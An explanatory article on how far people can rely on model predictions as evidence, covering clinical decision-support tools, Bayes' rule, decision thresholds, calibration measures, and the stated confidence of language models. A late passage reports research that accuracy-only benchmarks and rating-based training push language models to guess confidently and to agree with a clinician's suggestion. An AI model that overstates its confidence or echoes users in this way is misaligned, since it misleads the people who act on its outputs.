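# Whether people can rely on model predictions as evidence in joint human-AI decisions

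## What does it mean to use a model's prediction as evidence?

Doctors, judges, lenders and forecasters now often have a computer model's prediction available when they make decisions. The model may be a short statistical formula, a neural network that reads X-rays, or a large language model like those behind today's chatbots. Its output may be a warning flag, a probability or a paragraph of advice. In most of these settings, a person still makes the final decision and must judge how much the output should change what they already believe. Much of the research comes from medicine, where the stakes are clear and researchers can count the errors.

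Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who sees patients on her own, had to make such a decision about a four-month-old boy. He had a fever and a stuffy nose, and she thought it was a cold. Then a yellow box appeared on her screen with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened to his heart, heard a whoosh and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri told NPR, for *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, that on any other day she would have missed it. The box came from AI Consult, which runs OpenAI's GPT-4o over a clinician's notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal.

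### Adopting, updating, looking again

Njeri could have adopted the output as her answer and referred the boy at once. She could also have updated on it, which means raising her own estimate of the chance of heart disease and then asking whether the new estimate called for action. Instead, she took the alert as a reason to examine him again. The whoosh she heard through the stethoscope would have justified the referral even if she had decided to listen by tossing a coin, so the referral depended very little on how trustworthy the alert was.

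The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software built for each of these uses. Its guidance document *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers "computer-assisted detection", software that prompts a clinician to look again at parts of an image that may reveal something abnormal, such as a possible polyp on a scan of the colon. Health Imaging's *FDA publishes final versions of 510(k) and premarket approval guidelines for CAD* contrasts this with diagnosis software, which assesses the disease or predicts how likely it is. The doctor can use that output to update their own opinion. LumineticsCore, which examines the retina for damage from diabetes, is built for adoption. *FDA permits marketing of LumineticsCore (formerly known as IDx-DR)*, an account by its maker, Digital Diagnostics, says it produces an assessment without any clinician also interpreting the image. A family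 doctor with no training in eye disease has hardly any opinion of their own to compare with that assessment.

US law also treats adoption differently from the other uses. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which functions qualify. According to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), one condition is that the software must let professionals review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation.

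In interviews for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), nine of ten physicians said they would start with the patient summary, then check their thinking against a medical algorithm, and turn to the AI recommendation last. This order may not matter much for accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI's opinion came before or after their own.

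How accurate a model needs to be depends greatly on how a person uses its prediction. Adopting the model's answer is the extreme form of deference (letting another's opinion guide one's own), and it makes sense only if the model does better than the person would on cases like this one. A prompt to look again only has to be right often enough to justify the time spent checking. Njeri finds AI Consult's recommendations helpful about half the time, which may be good enough for prompts but would be a poor record if Njeri simply adopted them.

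*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of such a tool with 103 clinical officers and more than 9,000 patients. The clinicians were free to accept, modify or ignore the tool's advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and rated about 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of those cases and partly in another 57.3%. With the tool, clinicians had 1.74 times the odds of recording a diagnosis that the experts judged appropriate, but patients did not measurably benefit. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty range included no effect. The trial does not show how much of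 the improvement in diagnosis came from clinicians updating on the tool's advice and how much came from their taking a second look at the case.

### Evidence and Bayes' rule

Updating is the use that has an exact theory. An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) derives this condition from the rules of probability. It also derives a measure of the evidence's strength, the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

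The likelihood ratio fits into Bayes' rule most simply when one works in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are what the person believed before the observation, and the posterior odds are what they should believe after it.

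A doctor talks to a patient and thinks there is a 10% chance of a certain disease. A model then checks the case. The doctor knows from past cases that the model flags 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 80/10, or 8, so a flag raises the odds of disease from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of about 47%. The absence of a flag is evidence against the disease. The model leaves 20% of the sick and 90% of the healthy unflagged, a likelihood ratio of 2/9, so without a flag the probability falls from 10% to about 2.4%.

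The same calculation is easier to follow with counts. Of 1,000 such patients, 100 are sick and 900 are healthy. The model flags 80 of the sick patients and 90 of the healthy ones, so 80 of the 170 flagged patients, or 47%, are sick. Of the 830 patients it doesn't flag, 20 are sick.

The 80% is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. People often misread it as the chance that a flagged patient has the disease. To estimate that chance, the doctor also has to consider how common the disease is among similar patients.

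Suppose instead that the model flags 60% of the sick and 60% of the healthy. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the doctor who started at 10% should stay at 10%. The flag might read "highly likely" or "94% probability", or come with a page of fluent reasoning, but it would still be no evidence, because the healthy get the same output as often as the sick. The MSD Manuals' *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies* recommends explicit numbers over phrases like "highly likely", which doctors and patients both misread. Explicit numbers are easier to understand, but a number that the model gives equally often to the sick and the healthy is not evidence either. *AI Consilium* argues for judging the persuasiveness of AI second opinions separately from their correctness, which makes sense because persuasiveness is not part of the likelihood ratio.

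A model's agreement can be uninformative in the same way. A doctor who types "I suspect pneumonia" into a chatbot and gets pneumonia back has learned something only if the model would have been less likely to agree had the suspicion been wrong. This is a practical concern, as the title of *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) indicates. The instructions in that work require the model to ask, before analysing a case, whether the clinician wants to share their own assessment. If the clinician declines, the model produces its list of possible diagnoses independently.

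### From a probability to a decision

A probability of 47% does not tell the doctor what to do. That depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If the chance of disease is p, treating the patient risks a false positive with probability 1 − p, and holding back risks a false negative with probability p. Treatment is the better bet once p times the cost of a false negative exceeds 1 − p times the cost of a false positive. The point where the two are equal is the decision threshold:

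threshold = cost of false positive / (cost of false positive + cost of false negative)

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the version that doctors usually meet, 1/(1 + B/H), and credits it to Pauker and Kassirer. B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. It is the same formula, since B is what a patient loses when a case is missed.

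If a missed case harms the patient four times as much as a false alarm, the threshold for treatment is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. A doctor who puts the probability that the patient has the condition at 10% would not treat. After a flag, the probability rises to 47%, so the doctor should treat. We can measure the benefit of this change by counting a false alarm as one unit of harm and a missed case as four. Treating none of the 1,000 patients causes 400 units of harm. Treating only those with a flag causes 170 units, 80 from the 20 missed cases and 90 from the false alarms.

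Good evidence can also leave a decision unchanged. With these error rates and this threshold, the model's output can affect the decision only if the doctor's initial estimate is between about 3% and 53%. Below that range, the estimate stays under the 20% threshold even if the model flags the patient, and above it, the estimate stays over 20% even if the model doesn't.

The formula has limits in practice. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors have not used it widely, partly because its thresholds look implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. They also show that it double-counts when the disease is defined by the event that treatment should prevent, as with a recurrent blood clot. The formula also assumes that no further test is available. Pauker and Kassirer dropped that assumption in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) and derived two thresholds, between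 which the doctor should test before deciding. If a model's flag raises a patient's probability of disease into that range, updating on the flag gives the doctor a reason to look again.

### Private information

The likelihood ratio depends on what the person using the model already knows, as well as on the model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, whether something is evidence for a claim always depends on what a particular person already believes. For the doctor, the relevant ratio is how much more often the model flags sick patients than healthy ones among patients who share everything the doctor already knows about this one.

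How strong a model's prediction is as evidence depends on what the person using it already knows. Suppose the model reads only the chest X-ray and flags exactly those patients whose image shows an opacity, a pale patch on the lung. A doctor who has not seen the image raises her estimate of the probability that the patient is ill from 10% to 47% when she learns of the flag. A colleague who has seen the patch, and knows how common such patches are in sick and healthy people, is already at 47%. Given the patch, the model would have flagged the patient whether or not the patient was ill, so for this colleague the flag has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence.

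Private information, meaning what the decision-maker knows about the case and the model does not, works differently. A third doctor may see in the patient's records that an old injury scarred that lung, and may know that the model flags nearly everyone with such a scar, ill or not. For this doctor the flag is almost no evidence of illness, and the estimate should stay near 10%. Private information can also add to what a doctor learns from a flag. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) explain in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that an opacity may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough in the patient's history points towards pus from pneumonia, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely. The model in their experiment was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and had no access to any patient's history.

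When Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists the clinical history as well as the image, the radiologists' assessments moved closer to the verdict of five specialists. This suggests that the history contains useful information that the image lacks. But the five specialists had also read the history, so some of the improvement may come from both groups having seen the same information.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) define the marginal value of a model's output as the best result a person could achieve with both the output and their own information, minus the best they could achieve with their own information alone. For an expert who reads the same X-ray as the model, this can be close to zero even if the model is very accurate. It can also be far larger than the value of the model's output by itself. In their example, a disease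 affects one person in a thousand, and doctor and model each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, which is probably too low to treat. Two flags raise it to 83.1%, provided that the doctor and the model err independently. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio between a model's marginal value and its value alone can be anything from zero upwards, so a model's accuracy on a benchmark does not determine how much it will help a given doctor.

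Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, estimate a similar quantity from records of people's decisions. They point out that a low result may mean that the model is poor because its output has little to do with the outcome, but may also mean only that people's decisions already reflect the information in the output.

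Whether the doctor can rely on a flag therefore depends on several things assumed in the worked example. Where do the 80% and the 10% come from, and do they still hold in this clinic, for this kind of patient? If the model gives a probability instead of a flag, do events happen about as often as it predicts (calibration)? How much of the information the model used does the doctor already know, and what does the doctor know that the model didn't use? Should the doctor weigh the output against their own view, or set that view aside? When doctors see a prediction, do they adjust their judgment by about the right amount, so that doctor and model together decide better than either would alone?

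## What does calibration promise, and how is it measured?

A flag leaves the doctor to work out the probability of disease from the model's past error rates. Many models give a probability directly, say 40%, and it would be convenient to compare that number with the decision threshold and act on it. Whether a doctor can do this depends mainly on calibration. A model is calibrated if 40% of the patients who get 40% turn out to have the disease, and if the same holds for every other number it gives. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, define it formally. Write p for the stated probability, which is the number the model gives for how likely the outcome is, and let Y be 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one. Then the condition is

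E[Y | p = v] = v, for every value v that the model gives

The left side is the share of sick patients among those to whom the model gives a probability of v. The condition applies to groups of patients, so one calibrated model can give a patient 10% and another can give the same patient 40%. Gopalan and Hu see no contradiction in this, since each number is an average over a different group of patients.

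### Three models for the same patients

Again there are 1,000 patients, 100 of them sick. Model A gives everyone a 10% risk. Model B gives a 40% risk to 200 patients, of whom 80 are sick, and a 2.5% risk to the other 800, of whom 20 are sick. Both models are calibrated. Model C sorts the patients exactly as B does but is not calibrated, because it gives the two groups risks of 80% and 0%.

A reliability diagram shows this by plotting the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of cases in which the outcome occurred on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Model A has one point, at 10% on both axes, and Model B has two, both on the diagonal. Model C's 80% group is far below the diagonal, because only 40% of those patients are sick, and its 0% group is slightly above it. Where the curve is flat, higher stated probabilities do not go with more disease,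 and *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) treats long flat stretches as a sign that the model is poor at telling cases apart.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the groups' average vertical distance from the diagram's diagonal, weighted by group size. For Model C that is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.025, or 0.10. Most real models give nearly every patient a slightly different number, so analysts first sort the predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and then compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of positive outcomes there.

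The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over all cases. Lower is better. Model A is off by 0.9 for the 10% of patients who are sick and by 0.1 for the 90% who are healthy, so its score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Model B scores 0.0675 and Model C scores 0.10.

Some algebra shows where these scores come from. Take a group of patients who all get the probability p, and let q be the share of them who are sick. Their average squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) carries this through for all groups together. With ȳ for the overall rate of disease, the result is

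Brier score = average of (p − q)² − average of (q − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits this split to Murphy in 1973. The average of (p − q)² is the squared calibration error. The average of (q − ȳ)² is resolution, which measures how far the model's predictions separate cases with high rates of the outcome from cases with low rates. Higher resolution is better because it lowers the score. The remaining term, ȳ(1 − ȳ), is the uncertainty due to the base rate and is the same for every model.

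In the example, base-rate uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. Model A has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score is also 0.09. Model B's resolution is 0.2 × 0.3² + 0.8 × 0.075², or 0.0225, which lowers its score to 0.0675. Model C has the same resolution as B, because resolution depends only on how a model sorts the patients, not on the probabilities it assigns them. But C's calibration error adds 0.0325, which raises its score to 0.1, worse than A's.

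### Why the squared error rewards honesty

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of disease is 30% and wants the best expected Brier score. By the same algebra as before, reporting p gives an expected score of (p − 0.3)² + 0.21, which is lowest, and therefore best, when she reports 30%. If she reports 0% instead, her expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30.

If we score her by the distance between report and outcome without squaring it, an honest 30% has an expected score of 0.42 and a report of 0% has 0.30. Lower is better, so she does best by hiding her doubt. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and it punishes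 false certainty much more harshly. For example, Model C gives 0% to 20 patients who are sick, so its log score is infinite.

The same logic applies when a developer chooses between models, because an improper measure can lead them to prefer a model with the wrong probabilities to one with the right ones. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 32 performance measures and found that classification accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right, is improper at most of the thresholds that matter in medicine. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, appearing in more than half of the papers, while the Brier score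 and the log score each appeared in fewer than 15%.

### Calibration is not information

Model A is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling patients apart. Anyone who knows the base rate can build such a model by predicting that rate for every patient, without any information about individual patients, so a calibrated prediction is not necessarily informative.

Calibration isn't necessary for a prediction to be useful evidence either. Model C has a worse Brier score than Model A, but it predicts 80% for 80 of the 100 sick patients and 120 of the 900 healthy ones. That is a likelihood ratio of 6, the same as for Model B's 40%, and it raises prior odds of 1:9 to 6:9, or 40%. A doctor who has seen C's past results will read its 80% as 40% and its 0% as 2.5%, which gives her all the information in B's predictions. She couldn't get that information from Model A's predictions by correcting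 them.

*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) gives an even starker case. It rains on half of all days, and a calibrated forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain. A second forecaster gives 0% or 100% on 99% of days and is always right on those days. On the remaining days, it gives 49% when the true rate is 51%, and 51% when the true rate is 49%. The second forecaster is miscalibrated, but for any decision, people who act on its forecasts do at least as well as those who rely on the constant 50%.

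*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* calls a forecast useful only if its resolution exceeds its calibration term. Model C fails that test because its resolution is 0.0225 and its calibration term is 0.0325. The test seems right for someone who takes the model's probabilities at face value, but too strict for someone who can correct them. Calibration from the start matters in practice because correcting the probabilities requires a record of past predictions and outcomes, which a doctor using a new or purchased model often does not have.

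### What a calibrated number guarantees

If a model is calibrated, a doctor who has only its prediction to go on can do no better than compare the stated probability with her decision threshold and act accordingly. Gopalan and Hu prove this for any set of actions and any utilities. Of the patients given a 40% probability of being sick, 40% are sick, so the expected utility she calculates for each action from that number is the true average for the group, and the action with the highest calculated utility is the best one for that group. Conversely, if taking the predictions at face value is the best policy for every possible decision, the model must be calibrated.

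A calibrated model also lets the doctor know in advance how often she will be wrong. With B and a threshold of 20%, she treats the 200 patients at 40% and can expect 120 false alarms among them and 20 missed cases among the rest, which is what happens. With C she can expect 40 false alarms and no missed cases. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, call this property accurate loss estimation. They argue that it matters because people often learn outcomes late or never, as when a hospital cannot follow up all its patients.

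The guarantee does not ensure good decisions. It also holds for Model A, with which a doctor using a 20% threshold can do no better than treat nobody. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) proves that a calibrated model does not help everyone equally. In the table below, a false alarm counts as one unit of harm. A missed case counts as four units at the 20% threshold, as in the earlier example, and as one unit at the 50% threshold.

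| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 10% | 40% and 2.5% | 80% and 0% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.0675 | 0.10 |
| Harm, threshold 20% | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Harm, threshold 50% | 100 | 100 | 140 |

With a treatment threshold of 20%, a doctor does as well using Model C as using B, and causes half the harm she would with A, even though C has the worst Brier score of the three. With a threshold of 50%, C is the only model that leads her to cause harm, because she treats 200 patients whose real probability is below her threshold. A doctor who takes C's predictions at face value is misled if her threshold is between 40% and 80%, or below 2.5%. At any other threshold, she makes the same decisions as with B.

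The Brier score ranks C last because it includes many thresholds that no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues explain that the score is, up to a constant factor, the average loss from the decisions people would make if their thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. For ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries put the threshold for advanced surgery between 5% and 40%. Flores and colleagues propose a version of the Brier score that averages over only such a plausible range. Over 5% to 40%, the order in the example reverses, and the average loss from decisions based on A is about 1.7 times the loss from decisions based on B or C.

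Measures based only on how well a model ranks patients have the opposite weakness. The most common is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen healthy one. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave this figure unchanged, but doctors would then advise even women at extremely high risk against the surgery. They recommend that developers report the AUROC together with a calibration plot and a measure of net benefit, which subtracts false positives, weighted by the relative harm that the threshold implies, from true positives.

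### Measuring calibration on limited data

Each model in the example gives only one or two different probabilities, and the true rates are known. Real models give thousands of different probabilities, and an evaluator has only a sample of outcomes, which makes expected calibration error a fragile measure.

A tiny change in a model's predictions can cause a large change in its expected calibration error (ECE). Gopalan and Hu illustrate this with two equally common kinds of case, one always negative and one always positive. A model that gives every case a 50% chance of being positive is calibrated, so its ECE is 0. If it instead gives the negative cases 49.9% and the positive ones 50.1%, its ECE jumps to 0.499. Binning the predictions does not solve this, because the result depends on the number of bins. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both predictions fall into the middle bin and the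 error is 0, but with an even number, a boundary separates them and the error is 0.499.

Small test sets can also make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a calibrated model gives 20 patients a 40% risk, about 8 should be sick, but chance alone typically moves the observed share by 11 percentage points. With 2,000 patients, it moves by about one point. These chance errors do not cancel across bins because ECE adds up absolute gaps. Wide bins reduce the noise but can hide real errors that offset each other inside a bin. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best compromise is a number of bins that grows with the cube root of the sample size, so on the order of ten bins for 1,000 cases. Even then, halving the error of the estimate takes about eight times as much data. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic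 and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) notes that the calibration term of the Brier score has the same problem with bins, though less so on large datasets.

One solution is to let the data choose the bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* does this by fitting the best curve that never falls as the stated probability rises, which also gives an exact split of the Brier score with no negative components. *MCGrad*, by Tax, Haimovich and colleagues at Meta (2025), instead uses a measure without bins. It sorts all cases by stated probability and finds the run of neighbouring cases where the predictions and outcomes differ most in total. For Model C, that run is the 200 patients at 80%, where the model implies 160 sick patients but there are 80, a gap of 0.08 per patient across all 1,000. *MCGrad* also divides the gap by the amount of variation that chance would produce, because the size of a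 gap alone doesn't show how strong the evidence for it is. C's gap is about 14 times that amount with 1,000 patients, and would be about 3 times with 50 patients in the same proportions. A calibrated model averages about 1.6 times.

Calibration measures can also give untruthful predictions better scores than the true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which patients' true probabilities vary between one third and two thirds. A model that predicts each patient's probability exactly gets an ECE of at least one third on any sample, because each number occurs only once and the matching outcome is either 0 or 1. A model that gives everyone 50% gets an error close to zero. Hartline and colleagues prove that under every calibration measure known until then, replacing a model's predictions with their average never makes the score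 worse. A developer who tunes a model only for low calibration error therefore pushes it towards Model A. Hartline and colleagues propose a measure that splits the predictions into two bins at a random cut-off, squares the total error in each bin, and averages over all possible cut-offs. Its expected value is lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities.

### Which measures help with decisions

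Gopalan and Hu describe a measure of how much miscalibration can harm decisions, called the calibration decision loss. It is the most that anyone could lose on average by taking the predictions at face value instead of making the best use of them, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. This loss is at most twice the expected calibration error (ECE) and at least its square, so models with the same ECE can have very different losses. Suppose a doctor uses a model with an ECE of 0.05. If the model always predicts 50% when the true rate is 55%, the loss can reach 0.10. If it instead overstates every probability by five points across the whole range, the loss is only about 0.0025, because the error at any given decision threshold affects only the few patients whose predictions lie just above it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) accordingly describes ECE as only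 a loose upper bound on what a decision-maker loses.

Nobody can reliably estimate calibration decision loss from a sample. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) calls a measure actionable if a low value limits the harm from trusting the model, and testable if an evaluator can estimate it from limited data. ECE is actionable but not testable. The paper's alternative, cutoff calibration error, checks calibration over intervals of stated probabilities and is testable. But Bairaktari and colleagues note that a low value limits the harm only from errors that leave the predictions in the right order. So it would not fully limit the harm from a model if the patients it gives a 30% risk are sicker than those it gives a 50% risk.

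Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure can be both fully testable and fully actionable if people act on the exact stated probability. When every patient gets a slightly different prediction, a finite sample can't show how often the outcome occurs at any one predicted probability. In their solution, the decision-maker rounds the prediction to a coarser grid before comparing it with her threshold. Her average loss is then at most four times the value of their measure. Estimating this measure takes much less data than estimating binned ECE, since halving the estimation error takes only about four times as many cases. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, which it presents as both testable and actionable. None of this is settled practice yet, but rounding is easy, and a doctor whose threshold is 20% has little reason to treat 19.8% and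 20.3% differently.

Zhao and colleagues had earlier defined calibration in terms of the decisions people make with a model's predictions. They focused on models that choose between many possible outcomes, such as a list of skin diseases. For such models, full calibration requires every combination of probabilities to match the observed frequencies, and the data needed to check this grow exponentially with the number of diseases. Developers usually check only the most likely diagnosis instead. Zhao and colleagues prove that this protects people who choose between accepting that diagnosis and saying "I don't know", but few people who face other decisions.

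Decision calibration, their alternative, starts from a set of decisions that people might face. For each decision, the average loss that a person calculates from the predictions must equal the average loss they actually incur. For example, a model might split B's 200 high-risk patients at random and predict 30% for one half and 50% for the other. It would be miscalibrated, since 40% of each half are sick. A doctor who treats anyone above 20% would treat all of them and correctly expect 120 false alarms, so the model would serve her as well as a calibrated one. A colleague with a threshold of 45% would treat the half given 50%, even though their actual risk is below that threshold. Zhao and colleagues show that when people choose among a limited number of actions, the amount of data needed for decision calibration no longer grows exponentially. On images of skin lesions, correcting a model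 in this way led to better decisions than existing methods did.

### Averages that hide groups

All these measures average over everyone. Suppose half of the 200 patients to whom Model B gives 40% are over 65. Of these 100 older patients, 60 are sick, compared with 20 of the 100 younger patients. B is still calibrated because 80 of the 200 are sick, but its prediction is 20 points too low for the older patients and 20 points too high for the younger ones. A doctor who trusts B and uses a 50% treatment threshold leaves all the older patients untreated, even though 60% of them are sick.

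Multicalibration is calibration within each of many specified groups as well as overall. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced it as a standard of fairness in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). They worried that a lender could assign every member of a poor community that community's average chance of repaying a loan. The predictions would be calibrated for the community but would still shut out the members who could repay. They therefore require calibration for a large collection of overlapping groups, including groups that combine several characteristics. Their algorithm searches for groups in which the predictions are off, corrects those predictions and repeats.

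Requiring multicalibration also improves resolution. A model that gives everyone 10% cannot be multicalibrated unless every group has the same rate of disease. In the example, replacing B's 40% with 60% for older patients and 20% for younger ones lowers its Brier score from 0.0675 to 0.0595. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any model can be made multicalibrated without losing accuracy.

At Meta, Tax and colleagues apply a method of this kind to hundreds of models. Developers name the characteristics that matter, such as age or country, and the method finds the groups for which the predictions are off. In live comparisons, it did significantly better than Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits one curve to all cases, on 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 other models, it lowered the ECE in 86% of cases. But those models run on a web company's data, and a hospital with a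 few thousand records can check far fewer groups. Searching many small groups also turns up some large gaps by chance. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) tested group measures on two standard datasets and found that they mostly picked up noise unless the analysts allowed for it. When the analysts did, the measures usually revealed errors that the whole-population figure had missed.

Calibration for every conceivable group would require perfect predictions, so the groups must be limited to those that are large enough to check and identifiable from the data. A successful check applies to the population that supplied the data, which may differ from the next clinic's. The model's data rarely identify a group such as "patients this doctor is already worried about", although *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) defines a form of calibration that takes the person's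 own prediction into account.

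## How well calibrated are the probabilities that language models state?

A model built to predict one disease outputs a probability every time it runs, so an evaluator can compare thousands of these probabilities with what happened. A language model outputs text, so a doctor who asks a chatbot whether two drugs interact needs some way to get a probability from the model if she wants to know how likely the answer is to be right. Researchers use three methods, which can give very different probabilities for the same question.

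### Three ways to get a probability

A language model writes roughly one word at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next word. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can treat the probability of the letter B as the model's confidence in answer B. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that these probabilities were well calibrated for the largest models they tested. Calibration depended on how they laid out the question, and it improved when the prompt included a few solved examples.

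When a model answers in free text, its word probabilities measure how likely one particular wording is. "4 March", "March 4th" and "the fourth of March" share the probability of a single date, so each can have a low probability even if the model nearly always gives that date. Companies also often do not let customers see the word probabilities of their best models, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*.

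The simplest alternative is to ask the model for a number. This works with any model and takes only one run, but the number is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper in favour of a rival kind of model, objects that a language model learns how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they express it. That is a good reason to test stated probabilities before using them. They can still be useful, because further training can tie the number to correctness, and some models are right more often when they state higher probabilities.

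The third way is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. The disagreement suggests that the model was guessing, which someone who asked only once would not have seen. Repetition measures only how stable an answer is, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

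Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question directly and gives the letter B a probability of 70%. If the software picks each word at random according to its probability, the model will answer B in about 70% of runs. Many current models write out their reasoning first, and then the word probability can differ from the share of runs that end in B. Once the reasoning has ended in favour of B, the letter B is almost certain to come next, but in another run the reasoning may lead to C. The word probability now measures only how well the letter fits the reasoning before it. If a user asks for a number, the model may write "95%", which need not match either the word probability or the share of runs that end in B.

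### How training changes a model's confidence

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text to give the words that come next as high a probability as possible. They measure this with the log score, which is strictly proper. Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why models tend to be calibrated at this stage. If a model gave too much probability to a whole class of statements, scaling that class down would improve its score, and training should find such a simple improvement. Their argument covers calibration only at a single cut-off between more and less probable texts, which is weaker than a low expected calibration error.

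A calibrated model can still write falsehoods. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't learned. At best it can spread its probability over many dates, but it then has to write one. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Next, developers train the model to give answers that people rate highly. This changes the word probabilities for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 shows that the model's word probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before this training, but less closely afterwards (reprinted in Kalai and colleagues). According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), training on human ratings rewards confident answers whether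 or not they are correct, and fine-tuning often pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1.

Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, so guessing is always the better choice. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined work this way. If two models have the same knowledge but one always guesses when unsure, that one scores higher, so developers who compete on these scores have a reason to prefer it.

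Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2), and 9 points for 90%. The target works like the doctor's decision threshold, with a wrong answer in place of the false positive.

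The argument explains well why models answer questions when they should decline, but it explains less about the probabilities they state. A test that grades only accuracy ignores those probabilities, so writing 99% instead of 60% doesn't change a model's score. Developers who want calibrated probabilities would have to grade them too, for instance with the Brier score. Kalai and colleagues also do not measure how much of any model's overconfidence comes from benchmarks and how much from human ratings.

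### What recent tests found

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions that they had written for the purpose and kept private. Some required precise arithmetic or a mental picture of moving objects, and others asked for a particular word in a well-known book. A quarter concerned facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model had to give an answer and the probability that it was right.

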